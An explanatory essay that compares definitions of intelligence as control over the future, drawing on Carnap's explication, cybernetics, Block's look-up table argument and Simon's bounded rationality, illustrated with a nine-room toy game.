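# Can intelligence be defined as control over the future? Steering, keeping options open, optimisation and bounded rationality compared

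## The question, and how to judge a definition of intelligence

Control over the future is the capacity to affect which outcome occurs through one's choices. A chess player, unlike a spectator, has some control over how the game ends. Several writers have proposed that intelligence is this capacity, or skill in using it. Part of the proposal's appeal is that it does not refer to brains, language or school subjects, so in principle it puts people, crows and computer programs on one scale, which an IQ test cannot do.

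*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) recounts that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had examined more than 70 definitions of intelligence by 2007. No definition has won wide agreement since. Definitions close to control over the future are in everyday use, but they still cause problems. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and was told that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world.

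### Steering and keeping options open

Defining intelligence as control over the future can mean two different things. The first is that an intelligent system steers, which means it brings about outcomes that rank high in its own preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, wrote that if he thinks you are a powerful intelligence and knows something of what you want, he will predict that you will "steer reality into regions that are higher in your preference ordering". A preference ordering is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. He can predict the outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, just as one can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without foreseeing a single move. Yudkowsky called steering intelligent only if it is efficient and works across many domains.

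The second claim is that an intelligent system keeps its options open by acting so that many different futures stay reachable, whatever it may later want. In *A new equation for intelligence*, a November 2013 talk, the physicist and computer scientist Alex Wissner-Gross described intelligence as a physical process that "tries to maximize future freedom of action". He imagines alien astronomers who have watched the Earth for millions of years. They see asteroids strike it repeatedly until about 2000, after which the asteroids swerve or blow up before they arrive. The aliens know nothing about human wishes, so they need a physical theory of why the impacts stopped.

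That story shows an advantage of defining intelligence as keeping options open, which is that an observer can judge how intelligent a system is without first working out its preferences. Defining it as steering does require knowing them, and Yudkowsky accepted this. The observer must use some of the evidence to infer the system's preferences and some to estimate how strong it is. The remaining evidence must then fit those conclusions well enough to justify assuming that a mind is at work at all.

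The two claims often recommend the same conduct. Savings and good health serve almost any plan, so they are worth looking after whether or not a person has a definite aim. But the claims can conflict over commitments. Suppose someone wants above all to spend their life with one particular person, and marries that person. The wedding is a success by the standard of steering but a loss by the standard of open options, because every future with a different spouse is now harder to reach. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis used marriage as one of their examples against Wissner-Gross in the New Yorker in 2013. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) first protested at their criticisms and then reconsidered them.

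A defender of option-keeping can reply, as Wissner-Gross had already suggested in the talk, that giving up options now can open up more later. A traveller enters a tunnel, where there is only one way to go, to reach many places on the far side. An investor ties up money now to have more later. Marriage may likewise lead to children, a shared household and a second income. But this reply works only if more options follow. Suppose a person accepts a post for life at a remote weather station, wants exactly that, and knows that nothing further will follow from it. The choice narrows their future permanently, but few people would call it stupid on that ground alone, and by the standard of steering it is as good as a choice can be.

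So the same act by the same person can count as intelligent under one claim and unintelligent under the other. Steering uses control, and often uses it up, while keeping options open holds it in reserve. In the talk, Wissner-Gross spoke of an urge to "take control of all possible futures". This phrase blurs the difference, because only one future happens and the others can at most remain available for a time. Some definitions require both steering and keeping options open. *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information*, a forum post, includes putting energy into "goal-relevant work" and "preserving or expanding" future options in a single sentence. That sentence gives the person at the altar no rule for trading one against the other.

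### What makes one definition better than another

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would not have asked which of the two claims is true, because he thought that questions about how to define a vague word have no true answer. He called the task explication, which means replacing an inexact concept, the *explicandum*, with an exact one, the *explicatum*. Because the old concept is blurred at the edges, no exact concept can match it everywhere, so we can ask only whether a proposal is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, there is no "correct" explicatum, just as there is no correct choice of language.

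Some explications succeed almost completely. Mathematicians long had a loose idea of an effective procedure, a recipe that a person could follow step by step without ingenuity. Alan Turing replaced it with an exact account of what an idealised machine can compute. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats Turing's concept as the model case, but reports difficulty in explicating a related idea, the *feasible* procedure, equally well. Intelligence may prove as hard to explicate as feasibility.

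Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides the work of definition into two steps. The first is to identify the everyday concept at issue, using ordinary words and clear cases, and the second is to introduce an exact replacement. The first step is easy to rush. Scholars of probability had spent years attacking one another's definitions when Carnap looked at what each of them was trying to define. He found that some meant the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and others meant the frequency with which something happens in the long run, so much of the quarrel had been between people with different subjects. Something similar may hold for control over the future. Steering and option-keeping both fall under a broader concept, the capacity to make a difference, but a definition of intelligence has to name what a system uses that capacity for, and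 the two versions give different answers.

For the second step Carnap gave four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It should be exact, with rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful in stating many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the first three criteria allow. Carnap's stock example is *fish*. The everyday word, which once covered whales, is good enough for fishmongers. Biologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water, which excludes whales. They accepted the loss of similarity because many more general statements hold of cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates than of everything that swims in the sea.

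The fish example suggests a reply to the marriage objection. A theorist who defines intelligence as keeping options open can grant that ordinary speakers see nothing foolish in marrying, and add that ordinary speakers once saw nothing wrong with calling a whale a fish. By Carnap's standards, the objection shows that the definition is less similar to ordinary use, but that alone doesn't refute it. The theorist must then show that the option-keeping concept makes possible laws or predictions that a definition closer to ordinary use does not.

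In January 2026, Chen adopted Carnap's criteria to find a definition of intelligence that would allow fair comparison between people and AI systems. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had used almost the same list for definitions of artificial intelligence. Chen illustrates the criteria with definitions that fail them. Defining intelligence as the time a subject needs to run 100 metres would be exact, simple and easy to test, but it would fail on similarity. A dictionary entry that mentions the ability to "learn well" fails on exactness, because learning well means different things for a child and a computer program. A definition that relies on "memory" also fails on exactness, because one can add memory to a machine in a sense that has no human counterpart.

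Fruitfulness is the hardest of the four to judge in advance, because only later science can show which laws a concept will support. Carnap observed that numerical concepts are usually more fruitful than those that only rank things, and that ranking concepts are usually more fruitful than those that only sort things. In physics, for example, "22 degrees" has been more useful than "warmer", and "warmer" more useful than "warm". But numbers don't guarantee fruitfulness. Carnap noted that some psychologists had defined quantities by exactly described tests, then dropped them after finding no laws that connected the results with anything else. Chen therefore uses two stand-ins for fruitfulness, which are whether researchers can test for the property at a reasonable cost and whether a subject that does better in the test is also likely to do better in similar situations outside it.

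The criteria can conflict. Speed at solving a thousand equations is a simple and exact measure, but it is far from what people mean by intelligence. Conversely, Pei Wang warns in A General Theory of Intelligence's *Working Definition* that a theory that kept to everyday usage throughout would be too uncertain to yield much. Chen settles such conflicts by requiring that a definition not be seriously deficient on any of the four criteria. This is somewhat stricter than Carnap's approach, which used simplicity only to choose between concepts that were otherwise about equally good.

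Chen applied the rule to six definitions, then proposed a new one that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. Control over the future is not among the six, but Chen's findings on the two nearest definitions, maximising reward and adapting to an environment, partly apply to it. Chen found adaptation too broad, because bacteria adapt and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, yet hardly anyone calls them intelligent. A definition that required only some control over outcomes would include the same organisms.

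Chen argues against defining intelligence by reward, using the marshmallow experiment, in which children who put off eating their sweets received more of them. If we score each moment separately, the child who eats immediately scores higher, which is the wrong result. If we score only the final total, the child who waits scores higher, but we can't tell whether the child foresaw the larger reward or got it by accident. The first problem affects only definitions that ignore later rewards, but the second affects any definition based on results, including steering. Repeating the experiment reduces the second problem considerably, because a child who waits by accident will seldom do so twenty times in a row.

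Another of Chen's cases is a bigger problem for defining intelligence as control over the future. An ordinary person inside a robot of superhuman strength and speed would solve many problems that were out of reach before. The person's control over what happens next would certainly have grown, but nobody would say that the person had become more intelligent.

Peter Strawson made a more basic objection to Carnap's whole method. He argued that to replace a concept is "to change the subject", which leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear when someone states them exactly. Both have a point about intelligence. A new concept can differ from the ordinary one in places and still be useful for comparing two systems, but it may not answer someone who wants to know whether an octopus is intelligent in the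 sense that a neighbour is.

### Nine rooms

A small game shows the disagreement between the two versions in numbers. The player starts in front of two doors. The left door leads into a sealed room that contains a prize. The right door leads to a hall that opens onto eight other rooms. Entering any room ends the game. The player knows the building's layout and must choose a door without waiting at the start. Every door opens when pushed.

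An *agent* is anything that takes in its situation and acts, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. Here the agent is the player and the environment is the building. A *state* is one complete situation the agent can be in. This game has eleven states: the start, the hall and the nine rooms. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state in which the agent has a choice, such as "right at the start, then the fifth room". *Utility* is a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. If the agent wants only the prize, we can assign 1 to the prize room and 0 to each of the other rooms.

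An agent told to get the prize goes left. An agent that keeps its options open goes right, because it can then still reach eight rooms instead of one. Once in the hall, it has no reason to prefer one room over another, since the game ends in all of them. The two agents choose different doors only because the prize is on the left. If it were in one of the rooms off the hall, both would go right.

Several of the rival definitions also need a way to describe chance. A *probability distribution* assigns each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of ways to measure steering, requires one distribution for each action and a default distribution for what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The nine-room game has more than one plausible default. An agent that picks at random whenever it meets a choice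 of doors ends up with the prize half the time, while choosing one of the nine rooms at random gives the prize one time in nine. How impressive it is to reach the prize depends on which default is used.

*Entropy* is a measure of how uncertain an outcome is, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Eight equally likely rooms have three, because three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of rooms left, are enough to find the right one. In general one multiplies the probability p of each outcome by the logarithm of p to base 2, adds up the results and changes the sign:

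H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is 2.5 bits for the agent that chooses doors at random, where the prize room has probability 1/2 and each of the others has probability 1/16. It is about 3.17 bits for the draw from the hat, and zero for an outcome that is certain.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. If a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and always reports the result correctly, the report carries one bit about the coin. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever side came up, the report carries about 0.53 bits, and if the friend never looks at the coin, it carries none. Similarly, the mutual information between an agent's choice and what the agent observes afterwards measures how much the observation reveals about the choice.

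## Control, purpose and the look-up table: cybernetics and philosophy of mind from 1943

The player in the nine-room game goes left in order to get the prize. Many scientists of the early twentieth century distrusted such explanations, because getting the prize comes after choosing the door and so cannot have caused the choice. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow kept the idea of purpose without the backward causation. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

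### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its construction. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way but is not heading for any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself, because signals from the target keep changing its course.

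The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal determines the next correction. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 degrees has an error of three degrees, so it turns the heating on. When the error is gone, it turns the heating off. The present error causes each correction, rather than any later event.

Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that overshoots a moving light receives a stronger signal from the other side, overshoots further on the way back, and may swing more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. The three men noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more until the water spills. The men suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback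 in the nervous system.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves, though it does not define intelligence. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which requires predicting one path, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's. The essay suggests that people may differ from other mammals in reaching higher orders of prediction. The ranking depends on how a creature pursues its goal rather than on whether it succeeds, since a cat that predicts nothing may still catch a slow mouse.

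The essay is less clear about whether purpose always needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but also describes a frog that strikes at a fly too fast for any signal to correct the movement. Feedback is valuable where something may push the system off course, but the frog's case resembles the nine-room game, where every door opens when pushed and a player who has chosen correctly at the start has nothing to correct.

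### How many responses a controller needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, asked what a controller needs to cope with such disturbances. His answer, the law of requisite variety, appears in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of different possibilities, or the logarithm of that number when measured in bits. In a simple example, a room should stay at 20 degrees. The table shows the temperature resulting from each combination of weather and response.

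| Weather | Heater on | Both off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold spell | 20° | 15° | 10° |
| Mild day | 25° | 20° | 15° |
| Heatwave | 30° | 25° | 20° |

A controller with all three responses can keep the room at 20 degrees in any weather. Without the cooler, it can at best hold the room at 20 degrees on cold and mild days and 25 in a heatwave, so at least two temperatures remain possible. If it can only leave both machines off, the weather alone determines the temperature, and three temperatures are possible. The law holds here because no column contains the same temperature twice, so no single response can cancel two different disturbances.

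Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety left in the outcomes, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses. K stands for passive protection, such as thick walls. Three kinds of weather have a variety of about 1.58 bits, and two responses have a variety of one bit. With no passive protection, at least 0.58 bits must remain in the outcomes. This corresponds to 1.5 temperatures, which in practice means at least two.

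The table also shows why it is easy to confuse steering with keeping options open. The controller needs many available responses in order to keep the room at one temperature. If intelligence were defined as keeping many futures reachable, the controller would count as more intelligent for having a cooler, whether or not it used the cooler at the right time.

A controller with enough responses must also choose the right one, since turning on the heater in a heatwave produces 30 degrees. Ashby proposed that what people call intellectual power may be equivalent to a power of appropriate selection. He pointed out that in most puzzles the solver has to pick one element from a set, such as the right number of apples or the right arrangement of letters. Because machines can amplify a power of selection, he concluded that they might amplify intelligence as they do physical strength.

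Another Principia Cybernetica entry, *Law of Requisite Variety*, states that the available information limits how much appropriate selection is possible. In a variant of the nine-room game, someone hides the prize in one of the nine rooms at random. A player who knows nothing about its location finds it one time in nine. If a friend says only whether it is behind the left door or somewhere off the hall, the player always finds it when it is behind the left door and finds it one time in eight when it is off the hall, or two times in nine overall. That hint carries about half a bit. To find the prize every time, the player needs the full 3.17 bits and the ability to reach all nine rooms.

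### Does control require a mind?

An asteroid that hits the Earth changes the future more than any thermostat will, but it has influence rather than control, because it would not have corrected its course if the Earth had been somewhere else. A thermostat has control because it corrects for changes in the weather. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Dennett likewise separated causation from control, using examples of remote control and ballistic flight. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it does, but cannot alter its path after letting go.

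Shepherd's *The Contours of Control* makes a similar point about people. Frankie, a hopeless baseball player, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run, as he intended. His intention helped to cause the home run, but he did not control it, because he would have missed if the ball had come an inch higher. Shepherd therefore measures control by how often an agent would succeed across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. Bill hits the bullseye with 11 darts in 100 and lands within an inch of it with 46, so his degree of control is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.46 for landing within an inch. This measure separates skill from luck much better than a single result does, though it depends on which circumstances the observer includes.

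Dennett had analysed control in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. *Extended Control Systems* (Gentry, 2020) quotes his definition: for A to control B, A must be able to put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. To the extent that A cannot do this, A lacks control of B. The definition is stricter than Shepherd's in one respect, because being good at reaching a single state is not enough. By this standard, the room's controller needs an adjustable dial as well as a heater and a cooler.

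The word "wants" seems to imply a mind. If it does, defining intelligence as control explains one mental notion by another. Dennett allowed for wants that are not human states, and Gentry replaces wants with goal-states. On Gentry's account, a camera's autofocus system controls the lens because it has the goal of a sharp image and can move the lens to produce one. The photographer controls the autofocus system by turning it on, so control can pass down a chain in which only the first member has a mind.

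John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought Dennett should have been more concrete. In a draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), he recalled a definition of *can* for automata, machines that pass from state to state by fixed rules. Automaton 1 *can* put automaton 3 into state 7 if some sequence of output signals from automaton 1 would have that effect, even if it never sends those signals. The definition covers the power to produce an effect, but leaves out whether the automaton wants the effect or uses that power to bring it about. A random signal generator wired to a door *can* open it at noon in McCarthy's sense, yet nobody would say it controls the door.

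So control requires something that functions as a goal, but it remains to be settled how much that takes. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, argues that a thermostat has too little. Its switch closes at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens at 70, and this explains everything we might explain by saying that it tries to keep the room near 68. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sets a higher requirement for control over one's own actions, which is that the agent's mental states must make the difference to what it does. A person who raises an arm, for example, must be such that they would not have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it in similar circumstances with the intention. On this account, a digestive system has no such control, however reliably it works.

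Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. They call whoever sets the goals the *entity*, and whatever the entity uses to reach them the *system*. A thermostat is a system, and the householder who turns the dial is the entity. Being in control also requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as well as requisite variety and subsystems whose goals agree well enough. A group that can agree on goals can also be an entity.

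This division clarifies the word "control", but anyone defining intelligence still has to choose between the two kinds. If a fixed goal is enough, thermostats have a little intelligence. Someone who wants a continuous scale can accept that, as long as thermostats score close to zero. If control requires an entity that sets its own goals, thermostats are excluded, but the definition leaves "sets its own goals" unexplained, and that includes part of what we wanted to understand about intelligence. Researchers who measure control usually take the goal as given and ask how well the system achieves it. This avoids the circularity but leaves them open to an objection about how the system achieves the goal.

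### Block's machine

Ashby had accepted that a sealed box that kept solving hard problems correctly would show the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that such a box need not be intelligent, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else.

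Block first made the opposing view as strong as he could. Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. But human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock replies, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and, in his improved version of the view, defined intelligence as the *capacity* to give sensible replies to anything anyone might type. A paralysed person still has that capacity, and so does a clever person pretending to be stupid. Block even granted his opponents that somebody could define "sensible" without mentioning the mind.

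Block then described a machine. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is huge but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them and stores on tape every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a first sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

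The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent on the improved definition. But it only finds a match and copies out the next line. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". An intelligent machine and this one could therefore behave identically in every situation that arose or might have arisen, and still differ in intelligence.

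Block's argument excludes only one way of producing behaviour, and he accepted that intelligent beings could work differently from people. He imagined Martians whose conversation, films and scholarly articles are as good as ours although their psychology is quite different, and said it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

A look-up table could control a robot as well as produce typed conversation. Suppose the robot's eyes work like a film camera and record each scene as a grid of black and white dots. The number of possible grids is finite, and so is the number of sequences of grids in a given time. The same holds for the robot's other senses and its movements. Programmers could in principle list a suitable action for every possible history of sensations, and the robot would then act as a person would in every situation for the length of time the table covered.

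That extension takes the argument from conversation to control over the future. The robot moves the same objects and wins the same games as the person it copies, so it brings about the same outcomes. Shepherd's measure cannot distinguish the two, because the table also has entries for the changed circumstances. Dennett's analysis cannot distinguish them either. In the nine-room game, a machine can reach whichever room someone names by using a card with nine rows, one for each destination. A player who has studied the plan and worked out the routes has no more control over where the game ends than the machine does. Under any definition based only on outward effects, actual or possible, the two must score the same.

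Block also gives an example that doesn't need an enormous table. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. He either draws both games or wins one and loses one. This is a remarkable score for a beginner, but we can't infer from it how well he plays chess.

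### Size, work and structure

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table, and Block himself gave figures that support it. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. With 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that this does not matter, because a claim about what intelligence *is* must hold in every conceivable case, and the machine is conceivable even if physics forbids it.

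Block's answer is convincing against anyone who claims to have analysed the everyday concept. It is weaker against an explication in Carnap's sense, which has to match ordinary use only in most cases, so a psychologist could reasonably ignore a counterexample that will never exist. Block anticipated this too. He allowed that someone might offer the behavioural definition as a "rational reconstruction" to help future psychology, but replied that nobody had given any reason to think it would be fruitful. Those who define intelligence as control have to give a reason to think their definition would be.

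Relying too much on the size of the table would also be a mistake. Block noted that a tree of replies avoids much of the repetition, that Basic English has only 850 words, and that real people get bored, misread questions and ramble. A modest table with some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as a distracted person. Partial tables do exist, for example when a student passes an examination by memorising the answers to past papers.

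Hanoch Ben-Yami defended the behavioural view differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence, but that its linguistic behaviour shows this and its inner processes are irrelevant. If something is missing from the machine's conversation, a definition based on behaviour can exclude the machine without considering how it works. The missing element might be knowledge of recent events, which the tape cannot contain. Block answered that Robinson Crusoe would not know the news either. The robot makes Ben-Yami's position harder to defend, because its table covers everything it might see and do as well as what it might say.

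Others, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accept that the mechanism makes no difference to whether something is intelligent. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website as a supplement to their 2025 book, they define an engine as anything that converts non-mechanical energy into motion. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamsters in wheels have almost nothing in common inside, but all do this. Likewise, an intelligence is anything that does the work of intelligence, which they divide into prediction and steering. A stock market predicts share prices, the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, and neither resembles a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to other definitions for other purposes.

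The comparison is persuasive about Martians, but less so about the table. To tell whether something is an engine, we have to know where the motion comes from. A wound-up spring can drive a toy car, but it only releases mechanical energy that someone stored by turning the key. Block's machine is similar, because the programmers selected every reply and the machine releases their selections one at a time. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore count the work that went into making the table and credit it to the programmers.

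That answer depends on there having been programmers. Block remarked in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the tape had come about by cosmic accident. In that case nobody did the work earlier, yet the machine still steers as well as a person. Someone who defines intelligence by the work done now must either call the machine intelligent or add a condition about what happens inside it.

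Dennett suggested such a condition in response to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference. Sensible replies would count as intelligent only if the system avoids explosive growth in the amount of searching it must do. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on inner processing. He also thought the condition could not be stated satisfactorily. If a system only has to put off the explosion for as long as the task lasts, some version of his machine may qualify. If it must avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail, since our own thinking may only put it off.

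A well-known theorem in cybernetics does not supply a better condition, because a look-up table can meet its requirement perfectly. Ashby and Roger Conant published the theorem in 1970, and the Cybernetics Society quotes it as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". "Model" here means only that the regulator's responses correspond to the states of the system in the right way.

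Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, tries to say which internal structure matters. The paper defines intelligence as an adaptive system's capacity, within limited resources, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness across many environments. Structure is useful to the extent that it carries information about things that matter to the system's survival or goals, so a random table may contain a lot of information without being useful.

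A toy experiment illustrates the definition. An agent sees two bits, one that determines the correct action and one that is irrelevant. Djordjevic compared three agents. The first had learned the rule, the second had memorised the correct action for all four combinations of bits, and the third had stored only the irrelevant bit. After training, he estimated each agent's *adaptive reach*, its average success over a range of environments, using 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant bits.

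| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Training accuracy | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Table memoriser | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |

The rule learner and the table memoriser both got everything right in training, but the memoriser did much worse in new environments. Many of these had more than one irrelevant bit, and its table had rows for only one. This is useful evidence against judging a system only on the cases it has practised. It does not show that looking inside the system is necessary, because the two agents have exactly the same amount of useful structure. In the results, they differ in adaptive reach, which is a measure of behaviour, and in resource use, as the table stores twice as many bits and uses 50% more energy.

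Adaptive reach would not have ruled out Block's machine either. If the memoriser had rows for every combination of the four irrelevant bits, it would score 1.00 like the rule learner. It would need 32 rows instead of four, while the rule learner would still need only one bit. A wider test can therefore detect only incomplete tables, and detecting a complete one requires looking at its size. A definition of intelligence meant to exclude complete tables has to take account of how much a system stores or computes to achieve its effects.

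Block doubted that even this would rule out every unintelligent system. He imagined a computer that predicts what a particular person will do by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it doesn't need a table that grows exponentially, and Block thought that it arguably does not think. He admitted that he had not fully argued the case, and it is much less clear than the case of the look-up table. The simulator follows every step of the person's reasoning, if only at the level of particles, whereas the table contains no reasoning. Someone who defines intelligence as control exercised with limited resources could reasonably count the simulator as intelligent and not the table. But they would have to accept that intelligence is more than control, because two systems with equal control over the future could then differ in intelligence.

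## Rationality under limits, from Simon in 1955 to resource-rational analysis

Mid-twentieth-century economics used an imaginary agent almost as unrealistic as Block's machine. This "economic man" knows what may follow from each action, ranks all the outcomes consistently and calculates which action will serve him best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the social scientist Herbert Simon proposed replacing him with "a choosing organism of limited knowledge and ability". Simon wanted to explain how people and firms decide, and did not offer a definition of intelligence. Later writers adopted his idea of judging a choice in light of the chooser's limits, and some built definitions of intelligence on it.

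### Good enough

The theory of economic man requires a person to put a value on every possible outcome, and usually a probability as well, which leaves no room for unforeseen consequences. Simon's main objection was that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people make such calculations in situations of any complexity, or could make them. He estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each side can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. But when he analysed two such positions by searching only for lines that led to a clear win, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. A player who searches this way stops after finding a good move, without knowing whether a better one exists.

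Simon called the boundary between good enough and not good enough the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. For example, someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer of $15,000 or more. A rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, so a seller who turns down $16,000 may never be offered $25,000. Searching until an option reaches the aspiration level and then stopping became known as *satisficing*. The level tends to rise during the search when satisfactory options are easy to find, and to fall when they are scarce.

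The hall of the nine-room game can show what satisficing saves. Suppose the player is already in the hall, and the eight rooms hold unknown rewards between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each look into a room subtracts 0.05 from the player's reward. The player must look into a room before entering it, but can go back to any room already seen.

Let z be the best reward seen so far. Another look finds something better with probability 1 − z, and the improvement is then (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

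(1 − z) × (1 − z)/2 = (1 − z)²/2

Another look is worthwhile as long as this expected gain exceeds the 0.05 deducted for it, which holds until z reaches 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68. A player who has found a room worth 0.5 should look again, because the expected gain is 0.125. If the best room so far is worth 0.8, the expected gain is only 0.02, and the player should stop. The best reward seen so far never falls, so a look that isn't worthwhile now won't be worthwhile later, and the player doesn't need to plan several looks ahead.

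| Rule | Average looks | Average reward | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first room | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Stop at 0.5 or more | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Stop at 0.68 or more | 3.0 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Stop at 0.9 or more | 5.7 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Look into all eight | 8.0 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

The player who looks into every room ends up in a slightly better one than the player who stops at 0.68, but loses 0.40 to looking instead of 0.15. With this much deducted for each look, most of the eight options are hardly worth having. The table also shows that the aspiration level need not be exact, since a player who stops at 0.5 does only 0.03 worse than one who stops at 0.68.

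Simon's house seller has a harder problem, because a rejected buyer does not come back. Simon put off the question of how to set the acceptance price in a 1953 draft of the paper, then answered it in an appendix in 1955. Each day's price should equal what the seller can expect to get by carrying on and choosing well afterwards. The same rule applies to the hall if each room locks once the player moves on and the player must take the eighth room if they reach it. The eighth room is worth 0.45 on average after the cost of looking, so in the seventh the player should accept anything above 0.45. Working back in the same way gives an aspiration level of 0.67 for the first room, and the level falls with each room after that.

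Simon warned that this calculation requires almost complete information about future offers. Sellers who lack it can start with a high price, watch what buyers offer and adjust. He thought this "more bumbling kind of rationality" was what people actually manage in many situations.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the figure 0.68 takes effort too. The player could first consider whether the calculation is worth making, but that also takes effort, and so would considering whether to consider it. If the player must justify every use of time, and each justification takes time, they never look into a room.

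The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian found a way out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They pointed out that theories of rationality differ in what they optimise. The classical theory optimises actions and ignores the time spent calculating them. A chess program built on that theory would eventually find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Other theorists had tried to optimise the deliberation that precedes each action. However, choosing the best deliberation is a further computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian instead optimised the program that produces both the deliberation and the action:

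l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is a machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the average utility of running program l on M in those environments, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest V. An agent that runs this program is *bounded-optimal*. The formula needs no separate term for thinking time, because a program that thinks for too long will lose games or miss deadlines, which lowers its V.

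In the hall, suppose calculating the best aspiration level reduces the net payoff as much as one look does. A program that calculates 0.68 and then searches nets 0.63. A program with 0.68 already written into it nets 0.68, and even a program that stops at 0.5 without any calculation nets 0.65. The best program therefore never calculates how long to deliberate. A designer, evolution or earlier learning has already made the comparison.

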